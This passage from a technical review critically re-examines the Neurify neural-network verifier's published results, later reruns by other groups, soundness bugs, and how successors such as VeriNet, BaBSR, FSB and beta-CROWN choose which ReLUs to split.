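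The baselines also have different names. The 59.64% is relative to ReluVal's symbolic intervals, which are usually tighter than plain interval arithmetic. The difference may be small in this experiment, because when ε is large, most ReLUs in the first hidden layer are overestimated, and ReluVal concretises each one. If every ReLU in that layer is overestimated, ReluVal's ranges on a network with two hidden layers are no tighter than plain intervals.

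Large values of ε also dominate these averages because they produce the widest ranges, so the table mostly reflects boxes where few proofs are possible with either method. Narrowing a range from 1,271 to 624 is an improvement, but a range of 624 is still unlikely to settle which of ten labels has the highest score. A proof depends on whether the bound crosses the limit, and a much smaller change in width can decide that when ε is 3 or 4.

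### What ReLU splitting adds on the convolutional network

DCR has its own ablation, on the convolutional network. Wang and colleagues ran SLR alone and SLR with DCR on 100 images for each of eight values of ε, and counted the cases that timed out. A table in their appendix gives the proofs and counterexamples behind the second set of counts:

| ε | Undecided, SLR alone | Undecided, SLR + DCR | Proved, SLR + DCR | Refuted, SLR + DCR |
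|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

In total, DCR decided 151 more of the 800 cases, an average of 18.88 per 100 images. Wang and colleagues call this "18.88% more cases", but SLR alone had decided 416, so the number of decided cases rose by 36%.

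(Their summary of all the networks gives 91 safe and 476 violated cases for this one. The columns are the wrong way round. The appendix figures add up to 476 safe and 91 violated, and they show violations becoming more common as ε grows, as they should.)

A surprising number of the 151 extra cases are counterexamples. SLR alone decided nothing at ε = 10, 15 or 25, and 84 of the 85 cases that DCR added there are violations. The figures are consistent with SLR alone never finding a counterexample, since at every ε it left at least as many cases undecided as there were known violations. If it found none, DCR added 91 counterexamples and 60 proofs, 44 of them at ε = 5. SLR alone would then account for 416 of the 476 proofs, or 87%.

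How far the 91 counterexamples reflect ReLU splitting depends on what "SLR alone" did after computing its bounds. The reviewer who had questioned the rising graph also asked Wang and colleagues how a run could time out without DCR. A program that only bounds the network makes one pass and stops, so it should not need an hour. The published paper doesn't answer this, and "timeout" in that column probably just means "undecided". If the program also skipped the solver, it had no candidate inputs to test, so some of the 91 counterexamples might have come from the first solver call, before any split.

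DCR added the most proofs at ε = 5, where it reduced the undecided cases from 58 to 12. At ε = 10 it added only one proof and left 90 of the 100 cases undecided. A likely reason is that Neurify never splits the convolutional ReLUs, as Henriksen confirmed for this network. That leaves only 100 of the 4,804 ReLUs to split. Splitting these removes their own relaxation error but not the error carried over from the convolutional layers. At ε = 5 that carried-over error is apparently small enough for most proofs to succeed. At ε = 10 the program can settle all 100 ReLUs and still have a bound that is too loose. In Henriksen's own run, every undecided case on this network ended this way and none reached the time limit, so a longer limit would not have helped.

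Henriksen also found an error in how the program splits this network, which puts some of the 60 extra proofs in doubt. Neurify keeps one formula for a ReLU's input and a separate allowance for the error from earlier layers. In the fully connected networks, it starts splitting at the first layer, where there is no such error, so the sign of the formula shows whether the ReLU is on or off. After unsplit convolutional layers, the formula and the ReLU's actual input can have different signs. Suppose the formula may be too low by up to 1. If it gives −0.4 for some network input, the ReLU's actual input could be 0.3, but the program would place that network input only in the case where the ReLU is off and would bound the output as if this ReLU contributed nothing. If that network input violated the property, Neurify could miss the violation and report a false proof.

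The fix is to let the two cases overlap. The "on" case should include every input where the formula plus its largest possible error is at least 0, and the "off" case every input where the formula plus its lowest possible error is below 0. Henriksen made this change for his own tests and noted that no official fix existed. Wang and colleagues may have used the faulty constraints in their ablation. It is unknown how many proofs this would affect, but wrong proofs seem rare in general, as Brix and Noll found two in 7,000 analyses.

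This ablation, on the convolutional network, measures what ReLU splitting adds over no splitting at all, while the comparison with ReluVal + SLR measures what it adds over bisecting pixels. Nearly all the proofs on the convolutional network needed no splits, and splitting added proofs mainly in a narrow range around ε = 5. On the small fully connected networks, where Neurify could split every ReLU, DCR seems to have helped over a wider range of ε.

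### Deeper searches and failed attacks

Changing the time limit affects these counts less than one might expect, because running time grows exponentially with the depth of the search tree. If each extra level doubles the time, extending the limit from 600 seconds to an hour adds only 2.6 levels. The different limits in these experiments therefore probably matter less than the different images and values of ε. Wang and colleagues suggest using the depth reached so far to estimate how much of an analysis remains.

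The Carlini-Wagner attack missed more than half of the 60 violations that Neurify found on the fully connected networks. It too gained little from more attempts, finding only about two more violations with twenty random starting points than with five, so adding more starts would probably not have closed the gap.

Gradient searches may only need better starting points to find violations in these networks. Henriksen started one from the spurious counterexamples that the linear solver returns, and it found almost all the known violations on the same fully connected networks without splitting. Neurify tests these candidates once and then discards them, but they were evidently often close to real violations. More than half of DCR's measured gain on the convolutional network consists of counterexamples, so a program could perhaps have obtained much of that gain without splitting ReLUs.

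### A driving network and malware detectors

The driving network takes a 100-by-100-pixel colour image (30,000 inputs) and outputs a steering angle. Wang and colleagues required the angle to stay within 30 degrees of the original. They describe Neurify as the first formal tool to check such properties on a network with over 10,000 ReLUs. They used ten random images and a one-hour time limit.

When every input could change independently by up to ε, Neurify proved five of the ten cases at ε = 1 and one at ε = 2. At ε = 5 it proved none and refuted seven, and at ε = 8 it refuted all ten. When the limit applied to the sum of all the changes, it proved all ten cases at 100 and at 200 but only one at 300. These limits on the sum are strict for an image with 30,000 inputs, since changing each input by 1 gives a sum of 30,000.

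Neurify proved all ten cases for brightness changes of up to 10 and for contrast changes of 1%. At a brightness change of 100 it proved one and refuted seven. These two kinds of property make up half of the 200 cases in the detailed results, and for them Neurify bisects all the inputs together instead of splitting ReLUs. They are evidence that SLR works on a large network, but they say nothing about DCR. (The paper's summary lists 220 cases for this network, without explaining the other 20.)

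The cases with independent changes may also be weak evidence about DCR. The network has two convolutional layers with a total of 10,176 ReLUs and a fully connected layer with 100. If Neurify skipped the convolutional layers here as well, it could split only about 1% of the ReLUs. Wang and colleagues did not run SLR alone on this network, so their results don't show how many of the proofs needed any splits.

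The three malware detectors have far more inputs but few ReLUs (100, 210 and 400). They are trained on Drebin, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, each described by 545,334 yes-or-no features. The property to verify is that adding permissions to a malicious app, without changing what it does, never makes the network classify it as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested 100 malicious apps at five settings from 10 to 200, presumably the number of permissions an attacker may add. At 10, Neurify proved every case on all three networks. At 200, in order of network size, it proved 77, 70 and 11 cases, refuted 12, 8 and 15, and left 11, 22 and 74 undecided. Allowing more permissions can create violations but cannot remove any, so this time the summary table is correct and the detailed table has the "safe" and "violated" rows swapped.

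If the settings do count permissions, at most 200 of the 545,334 input features can vary, so the box has fewer free dimensions than an MNIST image. The number of ReLUs seems to be the bigger obstacle, since many more cases stayed undecided on the 400-ReLU network.

Binary features also complicate the counterexamples. A proof for every value between 0 and 1 remains valid because it covers both possible values. But a linear solver can return an input in which an app has 0.4 of a permission, which no real app can have. Wang and colleagues do not mention rounding these inputs before running the network on them. If they did not round them, some of the refuted cases might hold for every real app.

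## What other groups found when they ran Neurify

The Neurify paper compares finished programs, so its results depend on both the method and the quality of the code. Other groups have since run Neurify on their own machines, and some changed one part at a time. In the largest such test, Brix and Noll rewrote part of Neurify's code to make Debona 1.0, then gave it a new lower line to make Debona 1.1. They ran all three programs on 1,000 MNIST test images per network, with eight cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a limit of one hour per image. Four of the seven networks are the MNIST networks from the Neurify paper, and Brix and Noll trained the other three. They set ε to 10 for the fully connected networks and to 5 for the convolutional one.

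### How much of the speed was code?

These are the average times per image, in seconds. "2 × 24" stands for two hidden layers of 24 ReLUs each.

| Network | Neurify | Debona 1.0 | Debona 1.1 | Speedup from new code | Further speedup from new lower line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 2 × 50 | 83.8 | 31.1 | 13.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 × 512 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
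| 3 × 24 | 16.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 × 50 | 134.5 | 75.0 | 29.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 × 24 | 91.1 | 75.6 | 42.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Convolutional | 2.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

On the fully connected networks, the new code cut the running time by 17 to 74%, and the new lower line brought the total cut to between 53 and 94%. Each change made the program about 2.3 times as fast by geometric mean. The new code, Debona 1.0, keeps all the threads busy, stops solving a linear program after 30 seconds, and fixes bugs that had made Neurify fail or skip parts of the search.

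The two changes saved time in different ways. On the 2 × 50 network, Neurify examined 2,833 parts per image on average and Debona 1.0 examined 2,728, so the new code saved time mainly by handling each part faster (11 milliseconds instead of 30). Debona 1.1 also took 11 milliseconds per part but examined only 1,198 parts. In theory, its bounds take longer to compute as the number of layers grows, but the time per part stayed at 38 milliseconds even on the five-layer network.

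The 94% comes from the 2 × 512 network and mostly reflects how fast the programs find counterexamples on easy images. Brix and Noll average only over images that all three programs solved, which on this network means at most 236 of the 1,000, and at most 12 of those are proofs. Debona 1.1 also found fewer counterexamples than Neurify on this network (224 against 252), although it proved more images safe (59 against 12). Brix and Noll suspect that the new bounds changed the search order, so that Debona did not reach some counterexamples within the hour.

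On the convolutional network, Debona took about twice as long as Neurify because of extra preprocessing, but it left 98 images undecided instead of 290. All but one of the extra decisions came from the new lower line, since Debona 1.0 proved 674 images safe, one more than Neurify, and Debona 1.1 proved 865. The new line also narrowed the initial output ranges by 32% on this network, compared with 11 to 25% on the others. This larger reduction fits the earlier evidence that Neurify cannot decide more images here because of error from convolutional layers that it never splits, as a tighter line reduces that error directly.

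### One formula and a list of errors

Debona 1.0 keeps the shortcut in Neurify's released code that makes a neuron's lower and upper formulas parallel. Henriksen and Lomuscio explain the same shortcut in their 2020 paper on VeriNet. The program stores a single formula for each neuron, computed as if every earlier ReLU followed its lower line. It also stores one number per earlier ReLU, the most the formula could change if that ReLU followed its upper line instead. Adding the positive numbers to the formula gives the upper bound, and adding the negative ones gives the lower bound.

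For g = ReLU(2x + y) − ReLU(−x − 2y) on the square, both lower lines have slope 1/2, so the stored formula is 1.5x + 1.5y. The two errors are 1.5 and −1.5. The formula ranges over [−3, 3], and adding the errors gives [−4.5, 4.5], the same range as before. The program adds the errors from paths that share a ReLU before checking signs. It does the same when it compares two labels at the output, which avoids the unnecessary slack in the Neurify paper's printed constraint.

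The shared slope loosens the bound at each ReLU, but the bounds over a whole network may well be tighter than those from the paper's formulas. Liu and colleagues compared bounding methods on two networks with ten hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, one trained on MNIST and one with random weights. They used their own version of Neurify's method, which relaxes the lower and upper formulas separately. Its ranges were narrower than ReluVal's but wider than Fast-Lin's. Fast-Lin uses the same two lines, so its ranges are probably narrower because it combines the paths, which the separate formulas do not. Neurify's released code also combines the paths, and its formula with a list of errors is algebraically equivalent to Fast-Lin's bound, so it should match Fast-Lin and give tighter bounds than the version in the paper.

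The survey's timings can't be used to judge Neurify's speed, because Liu and colleagues timed their own Julia versions of the methods, which they wrote to be readable rather than fast. Computing the bounds on the MNIST network took 64 seconds with Neurify's method and 0.135 seconds with ReluVal's. They suspect that the way their code handles polytopes caused the delay. They also left Neurify out of their timings of complete verification runs.

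### Do the published MNIST counts hold up?

Because Brix and Noll reused four of the original networks, their Neurify runs can be set beside the published ones. Both used a one-hour limit. The entries are the percentages of images proved / refuted / undecided:

| Network and ε | Wang and colleagues, 100 images | Brix and Noll, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 48 ReLUs, ε = 10 | 34 / 66 / 0 | 22.2 / 77.0 / 0.8 |
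| 100 ReLUs, ε = 10 | 9 / 74 / 17 | 21.5 / 66.3 / 12.3 |
| 1,024 ReLUs, ε = 10 | 33 / 6 / 61 | 1.2 / 25.2 / 73.6 |
| Convolutional, ε = 5 | 86 / 2 / 12 | 67.3 / 3.7 / 29.0 |

(The printed counts for the 100-ReLU network add up to 1,001.)

Allowing for different images, the results are roughly similar for the two smallest networks but not for the 1,024-ReLU network. The difference between 12 proofs in 1,000 and 33 in 100 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and even Debona 1.1, with its tighter bounds, proved only 59 in 1,000. Memory might have been a factor, since Wang and colleagues had 256 gigabytes and Brix and Noll had 16. But Henriksen and Lomuscio tested this network on a machine with 128 gigabytes, and Henriksen obtained no proofs at this ε. The images may have been unusually easy, or the released program may differ from the one used for the paper. Either way, the published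 number of proofs for this network at large ε should not count as evidence of what Neurify can do.

The convolutional result is also lower in both re-runs. At ε = 5, Henriksen and Lomuscio got proofs for 37 of 50 images (74%) after correcting the splitting error that Henriksen had found.

Neurify also looks much weaker with less computing power. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports that, with one processor core and a two-minute limit, Neurify timed out on 183 of 200 properties of a robustly trained MNIST network. The properties came from Bunel and colleagues.

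Eight cores running for an hour provide 240 times as much processor time, so this result does not contradict the published counts, but it shows how much those counts depend on generous limits.

Neurify did better in a broader test. König, Bosman and colleagues (2023), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, ran five complete verifiers at their default settings on 79 networks taken from earlier papers, with 100 properties for each network. They set ε to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 steps out of 255. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Neurify and VeriNet were competitive, and each solved many cases that the other missed. Neurify was by then more than four years old, and VeriNet's developers had designed it to improve on Neurify.

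A longer study by König, Bosman and colleagues, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024), explains why such tests are needed. Developers usually evaluate a verifier on a few benchmarks, often created for that purpose, and it is often unclear how they chose the competing programs. Testing a verifier at its default settings may also understate how well it performs when tuned.

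### VeriNet: the same bound, a different search

VeriNet uses Neurify's two lines and its single formula per neuron, so the two programs share the same bound but differ in most other ways. Henriksen and Lomuscio ran both on the three fully connected networks from the Neurify paper, with ten cores and an hour per case. VeriNet was about ten times as fast on most safe cases that needed splitting. They credit VeriNet's splitting rule, which can choose a ReLU from any layer. But VeriNet also uses Gurobi where Neurify uses lp_solve, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Debona's results suggest that differences in code could also explain part of the gain.

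On violated properties, VeriNet was 4,068 times as fast as Neurify in total time. This number depends on the time limit, because Henriksen and Lomuscio count each Neurify timeout as 3,600 seconds. The difference is still large, because VeriNet found every known violation in less than a second, while Neurify timed out on several. VeriNet split a ReLU in only one of these cases, so nearly all the gain came from its gradient search.

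The difference is smaller on the convolutional network. At ε = 5, VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images safe and Neurify proved 37. At ε = 15, neither proved any, and VeriNet found 19 counterexamples to Neurify's 12. VeriNet can split thousands more ReLUs because it can split the convolutional ones, but the share of images it proved safe at ε = 5 was only 10 percentage points higher than Neurify's. Debona's new lower line raised the share proved safe by 19 points at the same ε. The samples differ and 50 images is a small sample, but a better bound seems to have helped more on this network than access to more splits.

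### ACAS Xu on another machine

The ACAS Xu timings held up better than the MNIST counts. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, present LayerSAR, a verifier built on Neurify's code. They ran both programs on the first four properties for all 45 networks, using an eight-core machine and a one-hour limit. The times are totals in seconds, with the number of networks in brackets:

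| Property | Neurify, Wang and colleagues | Neurify, Yin and colleagues | LayerSAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 459 (45) | 572 (45) | 108 (45) |
| φ2 | 16,492 (34 or 36) | 19,821 (45), 5 timeouts | 63 (45) |
| φ3 | 601 (42) | 997 (45) | 11 (45) |
| φ4 | 55 (42) | 53 (45) | 6 (45) |

These times agree well, given the different machines. The five timeouts on φ2 may come from the networks that Wang and colleagues did not test. However, neither Yin and colleagues, Brix and Noll, nor Henriksen and Lomuscio ran ReluVal, so the evidence for Neurify's roughly tenfold speedup over it still comes from the original table.

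Yin and colleagues report that LayerSAR is 114 times as fast as Neurify, but the five timeouts make up 18,000 of Neurify's 21,443 seconds. Without them, the ratio would be about 18. Most of the remaining advantage probably comes from a step that Neurify lacks. After splitting a ReLU, LayerSAR uses linear programs to find the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, then computes new bounds over that box. This takes two linear programs per input variable, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. When Yin and colleagues shrank the range of only one input variable instead of all five, LayerSAR's total time rose from 188 seconds to 436,330.

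On ACAS Xu, LayerSAR took about 20 times as long as Neurify even when it still shrank one input's range, and it failed to verify most of the properties when it shrank none. Both results would be surprising if Neurify had split ReLUs on ACAS Xu, because splitting ReLUs never shrinks the input box. Yin and colleagues say Neurify used "gradient guided input splitting" in their experiments, which agrees with Henriksen's account, although elsewhere in the paper they describe it as splitting neurons.

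When they also replaced LayerSAR's relaxation with Neurify's and left everything else unchanged, the total time rose from 188 to 260 seconds. LayerSAR's lower line follows essentially the same rule as Debona's, so that rule gave a 1.4-fold speedup over Neurify's on ACAS Xu, within the range that Brix and Noll measured on MNIST. DeepPoly's relaxation took 270 seconds, slightly longer than Neurify's, so an adaptive lower line is not always faster.

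A similar test of gradient-based splitting took 7,066 seconds and left 21 properties unsolved, but it is weak evidence about Neurify. Yin and colleagues allowed each ReLU to be split only once and used the gradient to choose among ReLUs in all layers, whereas Neurify's released code works through the layers in order.

### Proofs that were wrong

In two of their 7,000 Neurify runs, Brix and Noll found that the program reported that no adversarial example existed when one did. This is strong evidence of an error, because anyone can run the network on the adversarial image and see the wrong label. Only 1,957 of the runs ended in a claim of safety, so about one proof in 1,000 was demonstrably false. The true rate could be higher, since a false proof is detected only if another run finds a counterexample.

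The errors probably lie in the splitting code, because Debona 1.0 fixes the bugs but computes exactly the same average output ranges as Neurify before the first split. Henriksen and Lomuscio also note that the single-formula method is sound, although the Neurify paper doesn't say so. A soundness proof covers the formulas, but it doesn't rule out a program that skips part of the region after a split.

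Neurify's results also varied between runs. Brix and Noll blame race conditions, bugs in which the outcome depends on which thread finishes first. They ran each case twice and kept the faster result, which if anything favours the less consistent program. Henriksen and Lomuscio left out six of their 1,350 cases on the fully connected networks because Neurify kept running after the time limit.

Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, looked for bugs by randomly changing networks and properties and checking whether Neurify, Marabou and ERAN still agreed. They report one bug in Neurify and two each in Marabou and ERAN. The Neurify bug is weak evidence of another false proof, because Neurify's developers had not confirmed it, and Xie and Zhang count crashes as bugs without stating which kind this was. Disagreement alone also doesn't show which verifier is wrong. *DelBugV* (2023) describes a way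 to find out by running the network on the counterexample that one verifier returned. If the counterexample really violates the property, the verifier that claimed safety is wrong.

Later verifiers have had similar problems. *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposed a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The library produced unsound bounds without warning for average-pooling layers whose window moved by more or less than its own width at each step. The developers have since fixed the bug.

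Rounding errors can invalidate a proof even when the code implements the method correctly. Henriksen and Lomuscio classify both Neurify and VeriNet as unsound in floating-point arithmetic, but in 2020 they knew of no case in which this had affected a robustness result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports such cases for MN-BaB, a later branch-and-bound verifier that stores its coefficients as ordinary floating-point numbers and only sometimes adds a small safety margin. MN-BaB wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy on all but one of a set of networks with planted backdoors.

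## What later verifiers kept of ReLU splitting

Reluplex and Planet split ReLUs before Neurify did, checking each ReLU's two modes separately in 2017. Planet had no rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and Reluplex split the ones it had to repair most often. Neurify added a ranking of ReLUs by their influence on the output, a linear program with only the network's inputs as variables, and a test of the solver's answers on the real network. Later tools replaced the ranking and mostly kept the test, and the fastest ones removed the solver. Some of their developers started from Neurify, while others reached similar ideas from different starting points.

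### BaBSR ranks by the gain in the bound

Bunel and colleagues use their branch-and-bound framework to describe Neurify as a method that branches on the ReLU with the highest gradient score and computes bounds with a linear program. They note that it has no particular search strategy and works through all the cases. Their own verifier, BaBSR, also splits ReLUs, but it always continues with the case that has the worst bound. It chooses which ReLU to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bound, instead of using the gradient.

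BaBSR first rewrites the property so that the network has a single output, which must stay positive. It then computes the score from a quick lower bound on this output. This bound uses the same two parallel lines as Neurify, but Bunel and colleagues took the bound from Wong and Kolter.

For an overestimated ReLU with input range [l, u], let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of both lines and b the constant in the ReLU's weighted sum. Let c be the ReLU's weight in the output with its sign reversed, so that c is positive where the bound uses the upper line and negative where it uses the lower one. The score is

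| min(s·c·b, (s − 1)·c·b) − ul/(u − l) · max(c, 0) |.

The factor −ul/(u − l) in the last term is SLR's largest error on one ReLU. Splitting the ReLU removes this error from the bound in both cases. The first term accounts for the constant b, of which the bound includes a share s before the split and either none or all afterwards. The possible changes are s·c·b and (s − 1)·c·b, and the minimum is the less favourable one.

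Ranking ReLUs by gradient alone ignores ul/(u − l), so it puts a ReLU with gradient 10 and range [−0.1, 3] ahead of one with gradient 1 and range [−3, 3]. If both enter the bound through their upper lines and b is 0, BaBSR scores them 0.97 and 1.5 and splits the second.

BaBSR also computes the weight using a single slope s for each overestimated ReLU on the way to the output, while Neurify uses the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a ReLU reaches the output along two paths, with weight 3 through a ReLU that is always on and weight −2 through one with s = 1/2. Neurify's score is 3. The weight in BaBSR's score has size 2 because the two paths partly cancel.

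Like Neurify, BaBSR can score every ReLU in one backward pass. Recomputing the bound for each possible split would be more accurate but could take two backward passes per ReLU. BaBSR therefore keeps only the bound's terms at the split ReLU. Bunel and colleagues found that these terms usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar magnitudes.

This shortcut can still pick the wrong ReLU, because the factor max(c, 0) omits the relaxation error of every ReLU that enters the bound through its lower line. For g = ReLU(2x + y) − ReLU(−x − 2y), where SLR gives an upper bound of 4.5, BaBSR scores the first ReLU 1.5 and the second 0, while Neurify's gradient ties them. Only splitting the second brings the bound below 3.5.

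The absolute value can also turn a large estimated loss into a high score, because the term with b is never positive and the relaxation term is never negative. For example, a ReLU with an estimated change of −2 would rank ahead of one with an estimated gain of 1.

In convolutional networks, Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest layer, the one with the most zero weights, often barely improved the bound. BaBSR therefore avoids splitting in a large convolutional layer with small filters until all the other scores are low. At that point, Bunel and colleagues consider the scores unreliable and suggest choosing a ReLU at random, preferably from one of the other layers.

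### Did the new ranking beat the gradient?

Bunel and colleagues write that BaBSR is "much more successful" than Neurify at selecting an effective ReLU. They tested this on two MNIST networks trained to be robust, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. The maximum change allowed to each pixel ranged from 0.11 to 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The first experiments used properties that MIPplanet could settle within 100 seconds. MIPplanet represents each ReLU's mode as a yes-or-no variable and passes the whole problem to the solver Gurobi. The other tools also had 100 seconds, on one processor core. Neurify timed out on every property, as did Reluplex, Planet and a simpler method called reluBaB. BaBSR did better than MIPplanet, and the verifier ERAN did about as well.

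Although this result is clear for the tools as a whole, it is weak evidence about their ReLU rankings. Both networks have two convolutional layers followed by a single hidden fully connected layer, which has 50 ReLUs in the smaller network and 100 in the larger. Since Neurify skipped such convolutional layers in Henriksen's tests, it could probably split only about 4% of the ReLUs in the smaller network and 2% in the larger, whichever ranking it used. BaBSR also had a faster linear solver, and running on a single core put Neurify at a disadvantage because it relies on many threads. A fair test of the rankings would have put Neurify's gradient into BaBSR and changed nothing else, but Bunel and colleagues did not report one.

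They also suggest, based on reluBaB's results, that good splits may matter more than tight bounds when computing time is short. ReluBaB splits the first uncertain ReLU it finds but recomputes every neuron's range with linear programs after each split, and it solved nothing. However, a linear program on the smaller network takes about 0.17 seconds. At that rate, solving two for each of the 1,226 ReLUs would take about seven minutes, so reluBaB may have run out of time before its first split.

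In longer runs on the smaller network, with a one-hour limit, BaBSR was far ahead of MIPplanet on the easy properties but slightly behind on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the rough estimates behind BaBSR's score become misleading after many splits. On the larger network, BaBSR stayed ahead throughout, but the search may never have gone deep enough for the score to fail, since each linear program took more than five seconds and an hour allowed at most about 700 of them.

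BaBSR was among the worst methods on a set of artificial networks called TwinStream. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network and subtracts one copy's output from the other's, so every ReLU has a twin. Fixing one ReLU's mode also determines its twin's, but BaBSR's score assumes that all the other ReLUs stay as they were.

### Counting the effect on later ReLUs

VeriNet's debt to Neurify is documented. Henriksen presents it as an extension of Neurify's method, and its splitting rule reads its scores from the same list of errors. Let T be the set of rival labels that could still overtake the correct one. For a given ReLU, let E_correct be the error it contributes to the correct label's output and E_t the error it contributes to rival t's. The score is

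|T| · |min(E_correct, 0)| + the sum of max(E_t, 0) over all t in T.

A negative error lowers the correct label's lower bound, and a positive error raises a rival label's upper bound. VeriNet multiplies the negative error by the number of rivals because raising the correct label's lower bound helps rule out all of them. It then splits the ReLU with the highest score, whichever layer it is in.

For a single output, this score is almost the same as BaBSR's. The error on the list is −ul/(u − l) times the ReLU's weight in the output, so it lacks only BaBSR's term with b. Henriksen derived the score from Neurify's list of errors, while Bunel and colleagues derived theirs from Wong and Kolter's bound, which suggests that they worked independently. The two scores also lead to the same mistake on g. The errors there are 1.5 and −1.5, and only positive errors count towards an upper bound, so VeriNet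 would split the first ReLU too.

Henriksen saw little difference between the gradient and an error-based score. A later paper by Henriksen and Lomuscio on their verifier DEEPSPLIT offers a possible reason. Both scores account for the direct effect of a split, removing the ReLU's own error, but not the indirect effect of reducing the errors of later ReLUs.

DEEPSPLIT estimates the indirect effect from how far a split would move each later ReLU toward being settled. Suppose a ReLU contributes an error of 1 to the input of a later ReLU, whose highest possible input is 4. Splitting the earlier ReLU should lower that maximum to about 3, a quarter of the way to 0, where the later ReLU would always be off and have no error. DEEPSPLIT therefore adds a quarter of the later ReLU's score to the earlier one's. It starts at the last hidden layer, whose ReLUs have no indirect effects, and works backward,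 so each score includes the effects on all later layers.

Henriksen and Lomuscio removed one component at a time on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs:

| Version of DEEPSPLIT | Cases solved | Time relative to full version | Average number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 75 | 1 | 8,643 |
| Without the indirect effect | 75 | 13.6 | 174,040 |
| With VeriNet's looser split constraints | 75 | 5.9 | 82,966 |
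| With Neurify's style of bound only | 72 | 176 | 1,470,569 |

The second row is much better evidence about ranking than Bunel and colleagues' comparison, because only the score changes. On this network, choosing better ReLUs to split cut the number of branches by a factor of 20. The bound mattered even more, as in ReluVal's ablation on ACAS Xu. The full version also computes a second bound with DeepPoly's lower line and uses the tighter range for each neuron. Without the second bound (last row), it took 176 times as long and solved three fewer cases.

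The third row covers splits at ReLUs whose input has no exact formula. Neurify avoids these splits on fully connected networks by splitting layer by layer. VeriNet handles them by assuming the worst possible errors, which makes the two cases of a split overlap. DEEPSPLIT instead gives each overestimated ReLU a variable between 0 and 1 that sets how far its output lies between the lower and upper lines. The same variable appears in all the constraints built from Neurify's formulas, so the solver cannot place a ReLU on its upper line in one constraint and its lower line in another, but the linear program is larger.

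### Trying a split before making it

A verifier can compute the bounds each candidate split would give instead of relying on a rough score. Optimisation researchers call this strong branching. It usually gives good splits, but trying thousands of ReLUs at every step is too slow.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a compromise called filtered smart branching (FSB). FSB shortlists splits using scores that take little compute, computes quick bounds for those splits, and chooses the best. The shortlist grows with the number of layers rather than the number of ReLUs. Since the paper's bounding method already makes several passes over the network for each case, the few extra passes FSB needs add little to the total time.

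FSB also favours splits that improve both resulting cases. A proof has to settle both, and a split that nearly settles one may leave the other as hard as before. For g, splitting the first ReLU leaves one case at 4.5, so FSB would split the second ReLU instead, provided that it reached the shortlist.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, compared the two rankings inside one verifier, with the same bounding method. They used three CIFAR-10 networks, 100 properties for each, and a one-hour limit:

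| Network | Average branches, BaBSR | Average branches, FSB | Average seconds, BaBSR | Average seconds, FSB | Timeouts, BaBSR / FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 509,609 | 208,018 | 226 | 118 | 6 / 3 |
| Wide | 217,691 | 116,913 | 118 | 78 | 3 / 2 |
| Deep | 205 | 41 | 6.1 | 5.7 | 0 / 0 |

FSB roughly halved the number of branches on the first two networks and cut it to a fifth on the third. If each timeout counts as an hour, BaBSR's six timeouts on the Base network account for 216 of its average 226 seconds per property. On that assumption, BaBSR took about 1,006 seconds in total for the 94 properties it settled, and FSB took 1,023 for its 97. FSB's gain on this network is therefore three more solved properties, with hardly any time saved on the others. On the Deep network most properties take only a few seconds, so fewer branches save little time.

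*Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* introduced a graph neural network trained to imitate strong branching. With bounds from a linear solver, it averaged 132 branches on the Deep network and had 4 timeouts, compared with 401 branches and 39 timeouts for BaBSR. De Palma and colleagues report that FSB is "strongly competitive" with this approach and needs no training.

### Split constraints without a linear solver

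Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana co-wrote *Beta-CROWN* as well as the ReluVal and Neurify papers, but few parts of the *Beta-CROWN* verifier come from those earlier verifiers. It extends CROWN to compute bounds and uses BaBSR and FSB to rank ReLUs for splitting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention Neurify among the verifiers that had combined ReLU splits with a linear solver. They wanted to eliminate the solver, which is slow and hard to run on a graphics processor (GPU).

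Earlier verifiers needed the solver to handle constraints on more than one variable, such as x + 2y < 0, because methods like CROWN cannot use them. β-CROWN adds the constraint to the bound formula with a nonnegative multiplier β. The resulting inequality is the same one that one can use to check Neurify's solver, with β in place of λ.

For g in the case −x − 2y > 0, the upper formula is 2x + 2.5y + 1.5. Subtracting β(x + 2y) and taking the maximum over the whole square gives this upper bound for the case:

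|2 − β| + |2.5 − 2β| + 1.5.

| β | Upper bound on g in this case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3 |

Setting β = 0 drops the split constraint, while β = 1.25 gives the same bound as an exact linear solver. Any value between about 0.84 and 2.16 is enough to prove that g ≤ 3.5 here, so β need not be optimal. The program adjusts β by gradient steps, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps per case. Stopping early can loosen the bound but, apart from rounding errors, cannot make it invalid.

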